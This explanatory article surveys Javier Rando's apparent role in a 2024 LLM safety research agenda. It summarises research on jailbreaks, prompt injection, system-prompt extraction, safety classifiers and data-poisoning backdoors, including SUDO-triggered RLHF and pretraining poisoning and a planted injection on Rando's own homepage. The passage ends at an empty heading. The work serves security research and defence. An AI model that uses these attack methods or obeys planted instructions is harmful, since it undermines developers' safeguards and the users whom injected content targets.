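# Javier Rando's part in "Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models"

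## The 2024 paper and what is known of Rando's part in it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict text, and so to produce it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. The research agenda *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), released in the spring of 2024, named 18 unsolved problems in making such models safe and posed more than 200 research questions about them. Its first author, Usman Anwar, was a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge. Javier Rando, then a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, is the third author and one of 14 marked as major contributors. The paper does not list who wrote which section, so any account of Rando's share is partly inference.

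The authors first posted the agenda online on 15 April 2024. Krueger and Anwar (2024) announced it on 6 June on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. David Krueger is the last author and was Anwar's supervisor. The peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* accepted a revised version on 2 September and published it on 17 September, according to the University of Oxford's repository record of Anwar et al. (2024).

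The paper has about 100 pages of main text before the references. Krueger and Anwar intended it for first-year doctoral students new to the subject. It contains 214 numbered questions, each meant to be roughly big enough for a thesis. Seventeen of them are in the two sections on security, the ones closest to Rando's own research.

### The 18 challenges

Seven of the challenges concern scientific understanding. Researchers cannot yet explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input without further training. They also have trouble measuring what a model can do, predicting how that changes as developers make models bigger, and determining what sort of reasoning a model does internally. Two of the seven concern the risks from single agents and from interactions among many agents, where an agent is an LLM that acts with some autonomy through tools such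 as code execution. The seventh is the trade-off between safety and performance.

Another six concern how developers build and release models. Training on web text produces models with unwanted behaviour, and later training struggles to correct it. Tests of models are unreliable. Tools for explaining a model's behaviour often give explanations that do not match what the model computes. The last two challenges concern security. The first covers jailbreaks, which are inputs that let a user get round the limits set by the model's creator, and prompt injection, in which input overrides the instructions of an application's developer or user. The second covers data poisoning, in which an attacker changes the training data to plant a weakness. The weakness is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal.

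Anwar and colleagues call the last five of the 18 challenges sociotechnical: whose values a model should have, how people might misuse it, whether users can trust it, how it affects jobs and inequality, and how to govern it. They count the other 13 as fully technical and list this among the limitations of their work.

### What the authors mean by alignment, safety and assurance

"Foundational Challenges" defines an LLM as aligned when it is "trying" to behave as some human actor intends. The paper assumes that this actor is the developer, except in the chapter on values. An aligned model can therefore still fail to do what the developer wants because it lacks the ability.

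A system is safe to the extent that it is "unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms", which depends on the model and on where and how people use it. Assurance is any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned, such as testing its behaviour or showing that its developer followed responsible practices.

An aligned system can still be unsafe if its developer wants it to be dangerous. The paper's definition of safety also fits the security sections a little awkwardly, since it leaves out intentional harm, while jailbreaks and poisoning are usually deliberate. Alignment with the developer covers these cases better, because a jailbroken model does what the user wants against the developer's wishes. Anwar and colleagues would have reason to study attacks even if attackers were rare, because they regard a model's weakness against hostile inputs as typically a symptom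 of deeper problems in the model or its safety training.

### How developers train an LLM

Much of the security discussion turns on the order in which a model learns things. Anwar and colleagues distinguish at least three stages.

In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model learns to predict text, most of it from the web. Pretraining the smallest model in Meta's LLaMA-2 family took 184,320 hours of graphics processor time, which the authors price at about $300,000. They estimate that the largest cost more than $2.5 million. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a person asks.

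The second stage is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on example requests and good answers so that it learns to follow instructions. The third is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which moves the model towards answers that people prefer. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and the LLM then learns to produce answers that score well. Developers typically use these two stages to teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

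At every stage the developer depends on data from strangers, whether people who write web pages or crowdsourced workers, so an attacker could in principle poison any of the three. The later stages also leave in place much of what the model learned in pretraining. Krueger and Anwar argue that current methods of later training mostly "hide" harmful capabilities rather than delete them, which would explain why jailbreaks can bring them out.

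### Rando in the spring of 2024

Rando began a doctorate at ETH Zurich in September 2023, with Florian Tramèr and Mrinmaya Sachan as advisers. In a CV dated 5 February 2024, Rando lists its topics as AI safety, language models and red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. An online CV under the full surname, Rando Ramirez, also lists contract work alongside the doctorate, starting in January 2024, for OpenAI's red teaming network, a group of outside testers who assess the risks of the company's models.

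After a first degree in data science at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, Rando took a master's at ETH, where one research project, under Tramèr, was on poisoning RLHF. Rando also co-founded EXPAI, a start-up that made tools for explaining AI predictions, and spent part of 2022 and 2023 at New York University working on the truthfulness of language models under He He. Much of the money came from funders interested in the long-term future. Open Philanthropy gave $30,000 for the master's, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave $30,000 for the stay in New York. Rando helped to organise two competitions for the 2024 edition of SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. In one, teams attacked and defended LLMs, and in the other they searched for backdoors that the organisers had planted.

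By then Rando had already written papers with a good many of the agenda's authors. The computer science bibliography dblp's *Javier Rando* page has the full author lists:

- In 2022 Rando, Daniel Paleka, Tramèr and two others attacked the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion.
- In July 2023 Stephen Casper and 31 co-authors, Rando among them, published *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Anwar, Krueger, Lauro Langosco, Peter Hase and Tomasz Korbak were also on that paper.
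- In October 2023 came a paper on truthfulness with Abulhair Saparov and He He, both later on the agenda.
- In November 2023 there were two papers on attacks, one on jailbreaks with Casper and others, and one on backdoors planted through RLHF with Tramèr alone.

The RLHF survey is the closest precedent for the agenda. It is also a catalogue of open problems by a large group, and seven of its authors, including Rando, co-wrote the agenda nine months later. Rando may have joined through this connection, though none of them has described the recruiting in the paper or the announcement.

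### Who wrote what

The agenda's only direct evidence of Rando's part is his place in the author list and an asterisk for "major contribution". He is third in both the April version, which has 38 authors according to dblp, and the journal version, which has 42. The 14 authors with the asterisk come after Anwar, starting with Saparov and Rando, and are not in alphabetical order. The order may reflect how much each of them did, but the authors do not explain it. Others, including Tramèr, have a different mark for an advisory role. Nothing in the front matter or the acknowledgements links a section to a person.

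Krueger and Anwar say more about the top of the author list. They give "major credit" to Anwar, who came up with the project, ran it, and did much of the research, drafting and editing. They do not mention Rando. They also note that they alone wrote the announcement and that it may not reflect the other authors' views. In it, they say that most of the jailbreak research then under way was of unclear use. Rando had been doing some of that research, and the remark cannot be taken as Rando's opinion.

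Anything more about Rando's part has to be inferred from the text, which does suggest his involvement. In the section on jailbreaks, Anwar and colleagues cite the paper by Casper, Rando and others at several points. In the section on poisoning, they use Rando and Tramèr's experiments twice, once to compare the stages of training and once to discuss whether larger models are easier to poison. They also refer readers to the backdoor competition. One of their open questions, whether an attacker can plant a general-purpose backdoor at any stage or only during RLHF, follows naturally from Rando and Tramèr's paper.

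Citations are weak evidence here, though. "Foundational Challenges" describes research on poisoning LLMs as limited and cites only two papers on poisoning at the RLHF stage, one of them by Rando and Tramèr. Anyone writing that passage would have had to cite their paper.

Rando was also one of several specialists available. Paleka, another of Tramèr's doctoral students, has the same asterisk and had worked with Rando on attacks since 2022. Casper has it too, and wrote about red teaming and the failings of RLHF. Langosco was the first author of a paper on detecting backdoors from a model's weights, a method the poisoning section describes. Tramèr co-wrote the RLHF backdoor paper and could have shaped the section as an adviser. According to Krueger, Anwar wrote a large portion of the whole paper.

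The asterisk could even reflect work on other sections of the agenda. Rando had published on truthfulness and the limits of RLHF, and the agenda has sections where either would have been useful.

Rando probably contributed to the section on poisoning and may plausibly have contributed to the one on jailbreaks. There is not enough evidence to say that Rando wrote either section, or any particular sentence or question in them. Rando lists the agenda among selected publications on a later homepage but does not describe a personal contribution to it. Until one of the authors explains who wrote what, quotations from those sections can be attributed only to Anwar and colleagues as a group, not to Rando individually.

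### Motives and later career

Rando's reasons for working on AI safety are easier to establish. The fullest statement of them is in *Javier Rando*, an undated profile from Rando's doctoral years on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. Rando thinks AI may become more intelligent than people and could improve everyone's lives. But Rando also thinks that "controlling this intelligence could be one of the most challenging problems", and that developers rushing to build it can easily overlook safety and security. Another worry is that people will gradually disempower themselves by relying too heavily on AI systems.

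The profile also includes the view that testers should look for a model's worst behaviour and adapt their attacks to the system in front of them, because the worst cases are likely to matter most. Security researchers tend to think this way, and Rando applies the approach to existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Krueger and Anwar say outright that the agenda does not focus on existential safety, though they see a growing overlap, so Rando's motives should not be confused with the paper's stated scope.

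In the summer of 2024, between the agenda's first posting and its journal publication, Rando was an intern on Meta's safety and trust team for generative AI. Rando has since joined Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. On a homepage whose newest papers date from 2025, Rando describes the job as being a safety researcher who identifies emerging threat models for LLMs. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Rando's doctorate was nearly finished at the time of that homepage.

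That homepage also lists current research directions, starting with data poisoning of the most capable LLMs. In a version from about the end of 2023, Rando listed red teaming at scale, dangerous capabilities and the oversight of superintelligent systems among the most exciting directions. Poisoning was not on that list, although the paper with Tramèr was already first among the publications below it.

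## Jailbreaks and prompt injection: the paper's questions and later answers

In all the attacks in Section 3.5 of the agenda, one party restricts what a model may do, through training or written instructions, and another party defeats the restriction with a carefully chosen input. Anwar and colleagues distinguish three cases by who attacks whom.

In a jailbreak, the user works against the company that made the model. In direct prompt injection, the user works against the developer of an application that runs on the model. For example, a shop might instruct its support chatbot to discuss only billing, and a customer might get it to do something else. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls a web page, email or file that the model reads while doing a task for someone else.

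Rando's own homepage once had a harmless example of indirect prompt injection. A copy from about the end of 2023 contains a request for language models to recommend Rando over every other candidate for jobs in AI and to discuss Rando in a comic voice, along with an invitation for human readers to report any funny results. The request targeted anyone who asked a web-browsing assistant about Rando, and that person might never have seen it.

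The section ends with 11 questions, numbered 115 to 125. Question 120, on whether developers can build a secure system around a model that is easy to fool, has the clearest answer. Developers can get fairly close to a secure system for a narrow range of dangerous topics, though experts have broken at least one such system. Questions 118, 122 and 125 have partial answers. On questions 115 and 116, researchers in 2025 and 2026 were still reporting much the same problems as in 2024.

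### Three families of jailbreak

Some jailbreaks exploit gaps in safety training, which covers far less ground than pretraining. A model may refuse a request in English but answer it in a rare language or in code, because its refusal training contained nothing similar. Others rely on persuasion, such as role-play, which Anwar and colleagues call "model psychology". In the remaining family, a program searches automatically for an input that makes a harmful answer more likely, and what it finds often looks like gibberish. (A backdoor can also act as a jailbreak.)

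Rando had worked on the persuasion family of jailbreaks. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), with Rando as last-named author, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write role-play prompts, so that a person had to write only one prompt by hand. They chose one request for each of 43 kinds of content that companies' rules forbid, and collected 45 answers per kind from each of three models.

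| Model | Harmful answers with role-play | Without role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 61.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 | 42.5% | 0.2% |
| Vicuna-33B | 35.9% | 0.2% |

The attack cost less than $3 and took under ten minutes per category. The researchers withheld the prompts and warned the companies before publishing. All three models date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

The Claude 2 figure is still useful for question 117, on whether robustness against one type of attack carries over to others. Other researchers had already tried automatically optimised text on Claude 2 and succeeded only 2.1% of the time, compared with 46.9% for GPT-4. Claude 2 therefore looked robust, but it was vulnerable to a different family of attack.

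Question 117 is also about why attacks that work on one model so often work on another. This is not very surprising for role-play prompts, since nothing in them depends on the particular model. It is harder to explain for prompts found by automated search, because the search tunes them to one model's internals.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

In 2024 almost every paper on jailbreaks defined success in its own way. Some researchers checked only whether the answer began with agreement, some trained a classifier, and some read the answers themselves. Anwar and colleagues therefore called for shared threat models, tests and measures. Rando later argued more generally that such problems are ill-defined and hard to evaluate.

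Shared collections of harmful test requests, such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench, are now in common use. But Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found no common procedure across the 12 defences they tested, so they had to follow each original paper's method. They warn that the results are not comparable between defences.

Another model usually judges whether the answers are harmful. Shah and colleagues checked their automated judge against 300 answers they had labelled by hand. Of the answers the judge flagged as harmful, 91% were, but it missed about a third of the harmful answers, so the rates in the table are probably too low.

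Other studies suggest errors in the opposite direction. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a team from the Technical University of Munich and the Canadian institute Mila compared four existing judges with 6,642 human labels it had collected. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance. The test was harder than everyday use, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. Even so, the results show how judge errors can inflate the measured success of attacks that try many variations and keep the best one. Every extra try is another chance for the judge to mark a harmless answer as harmful, and each such mistake counts as a success.

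Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran several judges on the same answers. Three general-purpose models detected between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. A purpose-built classifier detected 97%, but about one in six of the answers it flagged were harmless. A researcher could therefore report the same attack as weak or devastating by changing the judge. Both teams recommend checking a judge against human labels and correcting the attack's success rate for the judge's false alarms. That would improve current practice but would not yet provide the standard that question 115 asks for.

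Prompt injection is easier to score. If the attacker wants an agent to send a payment, a program can check whether it sent one.

### Automated search through text and images

Researchers who attack image classifiers can quickly find inputs that cause failures. An image is a grid of numbers, and the gradient, computed with calculus, gives the direction in which to nudge each number to make a chosen output more likely. An attacker with white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, can follow the gradient in small steps until the model fails.

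Text can't be changed in small steps, because a model reads it as tokens, words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and nothing lies halfway between two tokens. An attacker can use the gradient to find replacements worth trying, but then has to test many of them. In 2024 Anwar and colleagues judged such attacks much slower and less reliable than attacks on images, and not significantly better than attacks without access to the weights. This is a problem for defenders too, since they need strong attacks to test their defences. Question 116 is how to make white-box attacks efficient and reliable. Eighteen months later, Nasr and colleagues still called gradient-based attacks on text unreliable.

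Many LLMs now also accept images, which attackers can change in small steps, unlike text. While at Meta, Rando studied a difficult case, the company's Chameleon model. It converts each image into 1,024 tokens before processing it, so image attacks face the same obstacle as text attacks. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to imitate the conversion smoothly, which let them calculate gradients again.

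They tested the smaller Chameleon model on 80 harmful requests. Without an attack, it gave unsafe answers to 2.5% of them. With an image made for each request, it gave unsafe answers to about 71%. The standard text attack reached 64% and needed almost three times as much computation. A single image made using other requests worked on 72.5%.

Those numbers overstate how well the attack works, because they come from running the model with the imitation network in place. When Rando and colleagues put the request-specific images through the normal conversion, success fell to 47.5% for one version of the method and to zero for the other. The images also had almost no effect on other models, even a larger Chameleon. The text attack did transfer to one of the two other models, where it raised unsafe answers from about 9% to as much as 41%.

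Images can therefore be used to jailbreak a model, at least by someone who has the weights. Question 118 is also about whether developers have to secure each kind of input separately. Rando and colleagues tried circuit breakers, a defence that changes a model's internal representations. They trained it only on text attacks, but it still cut the images' success rate to 10% or less. It also often made the model produce gibberish, so the result is more an encouraging sign that protection can transfer from text to images than a working defence. The study provides little evidence on question 119, which is about how the design of a multimodal model affects its robustness. Chameleon was the only open model of its type at the time, and the researchers did not optimise images against the main alternative, in which developers attach a separately trained image reader to an existing LLM.

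### Filters around the model

A model that sometimes fails may be acceptable if the system around it catches the failures. Anwar and colleagues cite early evidence that two simple measures stopped gradient-based text attacks: rewording the user's input and rejecting very improbable text, such as gibberish. But attackers who know about a particular defence can design an attack to get round it, called an adaptive attack. In question 120, Anwar and colleagues ask for both secure systems and adaptive attacks strong enough to test them.

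The language model competition that Rando helped organise for SaTML in 2024 was a test of this kind. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*. The organisers put a six-character secret in the system prompt of a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 or Meta's Llama-2. The system prompt holds the application developer's standing instructions. Teams first defended the secret with extra instructions, a short program that edited the output, and a second model that checked it. Then they attacked each other's defences.

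Of the 163 registered teams, 39 submitted a total of 72 defences. The organisers accepted 44 after checking that the chatbots could still do ordinary tasks. Attackers then held 137,063 conversations and got the secret in 4% of them, but they broke every defence at least once. Conversations with more than one message from the attacker succeeded more often, making up about a third of the successful conversations and 18% of the unsuccessful ones.

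Some filters even helped attackers confirm a guess, because they could change a chatbot's reply when it contained the real secret. The three winning defences all used decoy secrets, which delayed attackers until they learned to recognise them. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that filtering would be harder still for anything vaguer than a short, known string. Their result bears on question 123, which asks how to stop system prompts from leaking. It suggests that developers should not have kept secrets in those prompts in 2024, but it does not show how well newer models would protect them.

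Filters have since worked better than that conclusion suggests. Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) checked the user's input with one classifier and the model's output with another, both trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could get past this system by scattering a request among harmless material, or by having the model answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the question.

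The newer system therefore judges each answer together with its question. A check on the model's internal activity that needs very little compute screens every exchange, and only suspicious ones go on to a stage that needs more. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, down from 0.38% for the 2025 version. Testers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that would get detailed answers to all eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

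This is good evidence, but it comes from a company testing its own product, and a footnote weakens it. According to the footnote, testers in the company's bounty programme had also failed to find a fully successful universal jailbreak for an earlier version, but experts outside the programme later found some, using substantial effort and automated tools. The wider evidence is also discouraging, as Nasr and colleagues got past all 12 defences they tried, including circuit breakers, mostly with success rates above 90%.

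Classifiers may succeed where the competition's filters failed partly because they protect long technical explanations rather than six characters. Six characters can be recovered from almost any encoding, but a long explanation tends to lose accuracy when it is disguised. Cunningham and colleagues found that two methods of evasion cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore get a worse answer, which makes the answer to question 120 a qualified yes for topics where the attacker needs accurate detail.

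### Turning back after agreeing

Many jailbreaks aim only at the first few words of an answer, because a model that begins by agreeing tends to carry on. Anwar and colleagues think this happens because safety training mostly changes how answers begin. Once an answer is under way, a safety-trained model continues it much as a model without that training would.

Question 121 is whether models can recover from such a start. The agenda's proposals are to train them on conversations in which the assistant agrees, then stops and refuses, or to give them a way to delete what they have written. Anthropic's newer classifiers limit the damage by checking an answer while the model is still writing it. They work from outside the model, so they do not show whether it could have recovered by itself.

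Automated searches exploit the same weakness. Most look for an input that makes the model begin its answer by agreeing, which is only a rough sign that the answer will be harmful. In the Chameleon experiments, changing the wording of the target opening raised the success rate from under 20% to about 70%. Question 122 is about finding a better target, and at least one now exists. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes tests of a 2025 method that rewards the search when a judge marks the whole answer as harmful. However, such a search may find inputs that produce harmless answers the judge wrongly marks as harmful.

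### Instructions and data

Prompt injection is possible because an LLM receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page all as text, and any of them can affect what it does next. The danger is greatest for agents, because they can act on a planted instruction. Question 124 is how to create reliable privilege levels, so that a model gives some parts of its input authority over others.

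Anwar and colleagues discuss two defences. In the first, developers could tag text as instructions or data and train the model never to follow anything tagged as data, although it is unclear how reliably this would carry over to new situations. The second, from the programmer Simon Willison, uses two models. A planner receives the user's instructions and can act, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text and stores what it finds under labels, which let the planner pass the contents around without reading them. A command hidden in an email therefore never reaches the model that could carry it out. This design may make the system perform worse, and in 2024 nobody knew by how much.

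A much larger test of indirect injection came later, when Rando was at Anthropic. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which Rando co-authored, reports on a three-week public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Each participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a comment in a code file. To win, they usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and keep its final reply from revealing this.

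The attacks succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-step attacks.

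Even 0.5% is too high to call safe for an agent that handles thousands of outside texts a day. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and attacks kept succeeding against all the models at a roughly steady rate. Several companies with models in the ranking, including Anthropic, had employees among the co-authors, but the organisers hid the models' names from participants, which removes one possible source of bias.

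The 44 test attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen model worked on Opus. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a weakness in how LLMs in general learn to follow instructions. They call for systems that keep untrusted text away from decisions about what to do, and cite several designs from 2025 and 2026, but the competition did not test them. The organisers have since repeated the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection.

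Developers can also train agents on known attacks, and question 125 asks how well this works. Training on more attacks does not necessarily give a better defence. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. The researchers attacked a small Qwen model with two automated tools and retrained one copy on each tool's successes. The copy trained on 7,132 attacks did worse than the one trained on 4,282. At worst, new attacks hijacked it in 19 of 40 test tasks, against 11 for the other copy. The larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the other three set-ups.

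The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in different words. They then rewarded the attack tool for finding new kinds of trick, and trained agents to check whether each action served the user's request. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the same 40 tasks, which the team had chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them. The small Qwen model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before.

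## Data poisoning and backdoors: the paper's questions and later answers

Data poisoning, the subject of Section 3.6 of the agenda, targets a model's training data, while the attacks in Section 3.5 target the finished model. In 2024 Anwar and colleagues considered poisoning attacks on LLMs highly plausible, and they ended Section 3.6 with six questions (126 to 131).

Researchers have since made the most progress on pretraining (question 126), and Rando contributed to much of that work. They also have a partial answer on whether a mere description of bad behaviour can teach a model that behaviour (129). Detection and removal (131) are still hard, and there is little direct evidence on images and unusual encodings (130).

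### How poisoned text plants a backdoor

During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more likely. This happens for every document, whoever wrote it, so an attacker can teach the model a rule by writing documents that follow it.

The simplest backdoor makes a model produce gibberish. Anthropic describes how researchers built one in a 2025 experiment. To make each poisoned document, they took up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, then added a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model trained on enough of these documents learns to produce random tokens after the trigger.

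The trigger almost never occurs in ordinary text, so the rule does not make the model worse at anything else, and a developer who tests the model on normal prompts will see nothing wrong. Someone can later put the trigger on a web page, and the model will produce gibberish if it reads that page while answering a question.

### A universal backdoor through RLHF

A universal backdoor, whose trigger unlocks harmful behaviour in general, is much more dangerous than one that makes a model produce gibberish. Rando and Tramèr (2023) showed how to plant a universal backdoor in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. The attacker is a dishonest worker who compares answers for RLHF. The worker writes a harmful request, adds the trigger word SUDO, and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one.

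The attack has to get through both steps of RLHF: first the reward model, which scores answers, and then the LLM. If r(p, x) is the reward model's score for answer x to prompt p, the attacker wants it to satisfy two conditions:

- r(p, harmful) < r(p, safe)
- r(p + trigger, harmful) > r(p + trigger, safe)

The LLM then trains on the same prompts. If the reward model has learned both conditions, the LLM should learn to give safe answers normally and harmful ones after the trigger.

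Rando and Tramèr simulated the dishonest worker by adding the trigger and swapping the labels in part of a public Anthropic dataset. They used Llama-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Poisoning just 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the trigger was present, the 7B version's accuracy at picking the safer answer fell from 73% to about 43%, and the 13B version's fell from 76% to 45%.

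The LLM itself was much harder to corrupt. At both model sizes, the backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the data was poisoned, roughly 2,100 conversations. An attack restricted to one topic, murder, needed 3%. Rando and Tramèr thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker, even though they had assumed that nobody checks the labels and that the developer reuses the same prompts in both steps.

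When they trained models on the poisoned data with supervised learning alone, as in instruction tuning, the backdoors did not carry over to new topics. RLHF therefore looked harder to poison than instruction tuning, but the consequences of a successful attack looked worse. Question 127 is which training stage is the most vulnerable and why.

### What it costs to test pretraining

Researchers in computer vision had shown that an attacker with $60 could poison the web data used to train large image models. Anwar and colleagues knew of no similar experiment on LLM pretraining. Testing this on an LLM costs far more because it requires pretraining the model.

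"Foundational Challenges" estimates in a footnote that training the smallest Llama-2 model, Llama-2 7B, costs about $300,000. The 184,320 hours of processor time cost about $203,000 at $1.10 an hour and about $276,000 at $1.50, and the footnote rounds up the higher figure. This covers only one model, and a study that compares several doses of poison needs a new model for each dose, which few university groups can afford.

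Question 126 is therefore about finding a cheaper substitute. Anwar and colleagues suggested that researchers continue training from a released, partly trained copy of an open model. The researchers could then measure what percentage of the training data an attacker must poison, whether poisoning works better early or late in training, and whether the backdoor is universal. Anwar and colleagues also suggested that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own training data and check which ones survive.

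### Pretraining poison in finished chatbots

Six months later, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), a group that included researchers at Meta, poisoned pretraining data directly in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. To limit the cost, they used 100 billion tokens of text, about 5% of a full run. In the main experiments, 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. They then gave the models ordinary chatbot training on clean data, using instruction tuning followed by a simpler alternative to RLHF, and tested four attacks.

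| Attacker's goal | Needs a trigger? | Result after chatbot training |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce gibberish | Yes | Worked on up to 100% of prompts |
| Make it repeat its confidential instructions | Yes | Leaked more than a hand-written attack, except in the smallest model |
| Make it obey harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Make it favour a product or a false claim | No | Shifted answers towards the attacker's choice |

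The gibberish attack still worked at 0.001%, or one token in 100,000. To judge whether an attacker could reach 0.1%, Zhang and colleagues relied on an earlier estimate that someone could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia by timing edits just before a public snapshot. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the dataset for the models they copied, so the attacker could poison about 0.27% of that dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies public discussion interfaces on other people's websites as another place to plant text, and develops a way to estimate how much of that text survives web crawling and filtering.

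The failed attack on safety is harder to interpret. Anwar and colleagues had reported Hubinger and colleagues' finding in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that standard safety training does little to remove a backdoor in most cases, particularly from larger models. But Hubinger and colleagues had planted their backdoors after pretraining, with a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data. In Zhang and colleagues' more realistic set-up, safety training seemed to overwrite the backdoor. Yet the trigger still often made the models ramble incoherently. They may have been too weak to learn to give a useful harmful answer, so the result is not very reassuring about stronger models.

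### A fixed number of documents

Zhang and colleagues measured poison as a percentage, as the agenda had proposed. A year later, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a percentage is a misleading measure. The agenda does not document Rando's role, but according to this paper's contribution statement, Rando designed and ran the main pretraining experiments, with advice from Nicholas Carlini and Erik Jones.

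The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models with 600 million, 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, following a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models saw far more clean text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 gibberish documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and some runs with different amounts of clean text.

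One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which allows a comparison with what an attacker would have needed if the percentage had to stay the same:

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed at a constant 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 5,400 |

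At the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues mostly used, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of this length for the 13B model. With a fixed count, the attacker's work stays the same as the dataset grows, and a bigger dataset offers more places to plant the text. If attacks required a fixed percentage, the work would grow with the dataset, and the largest models would be the safest. The agenda's question about percentage has no single answer, because the percentage an attacker needs falls as datasets grow.

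Souly and colleagues also tried the agenda's lower-compute substitute by resuming the training of Pythia, an open 6.9B model, from its halfway point and teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered most. This is good evidence that the substitute works, at least for simple backdoors.

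The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The team taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. This was supervised training, so an attacker can probably plant a broad jailbreak backdoor at stages other than RLHF.

Rando and Tramèr had drawn the opposite conclusion from their RLHF experiments. Their attack worked less well with two passes over data that was 3% poisoned than with one pass over data that was 5% poisoned, which suggested to them that the poisoning rate mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. This was weak evidence, because a second pass only repeats the same prompts. The question is still open for RLHF, which Souly and colleagues did not test.

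A theoretical result by Seddik and Seddik (2026) may explain why dilution protects so little. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, they analysed a single artificial neuron trained on poisoned data and calculated the trigger strength α needed when a share π of the data is poisoned. If the neuron's internal features barely change during training, α is proportional to π<sup>−1/2</sup>. If it learns new features, as modern networks do, α is proportional to π<sup>−1/4</sup>. Cutting the share of poison by a factor of 10,000 would then require a trigger only ten times as strong, compared with a hundred times in the first case. One neuron is much simpler than an LLM, so this is only a possible mechanism.

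The share of training data that is poisoned still matters for other kinds of damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured the damage to a model's predictions on ordinary text and found that it rises roughly as a power of the poisoned share.

The 250-document result has large limits. Gibberish and a switch to German are simple behaviours, and 13B parameters is small compared with the leading models. The team did not put the pretrained models through realistic chatbot training, and further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. Anthropic also says that an attacker's main difficulty was always getting any text into the dataset, rather than the exact number of documents.

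### Backdoors planted by description

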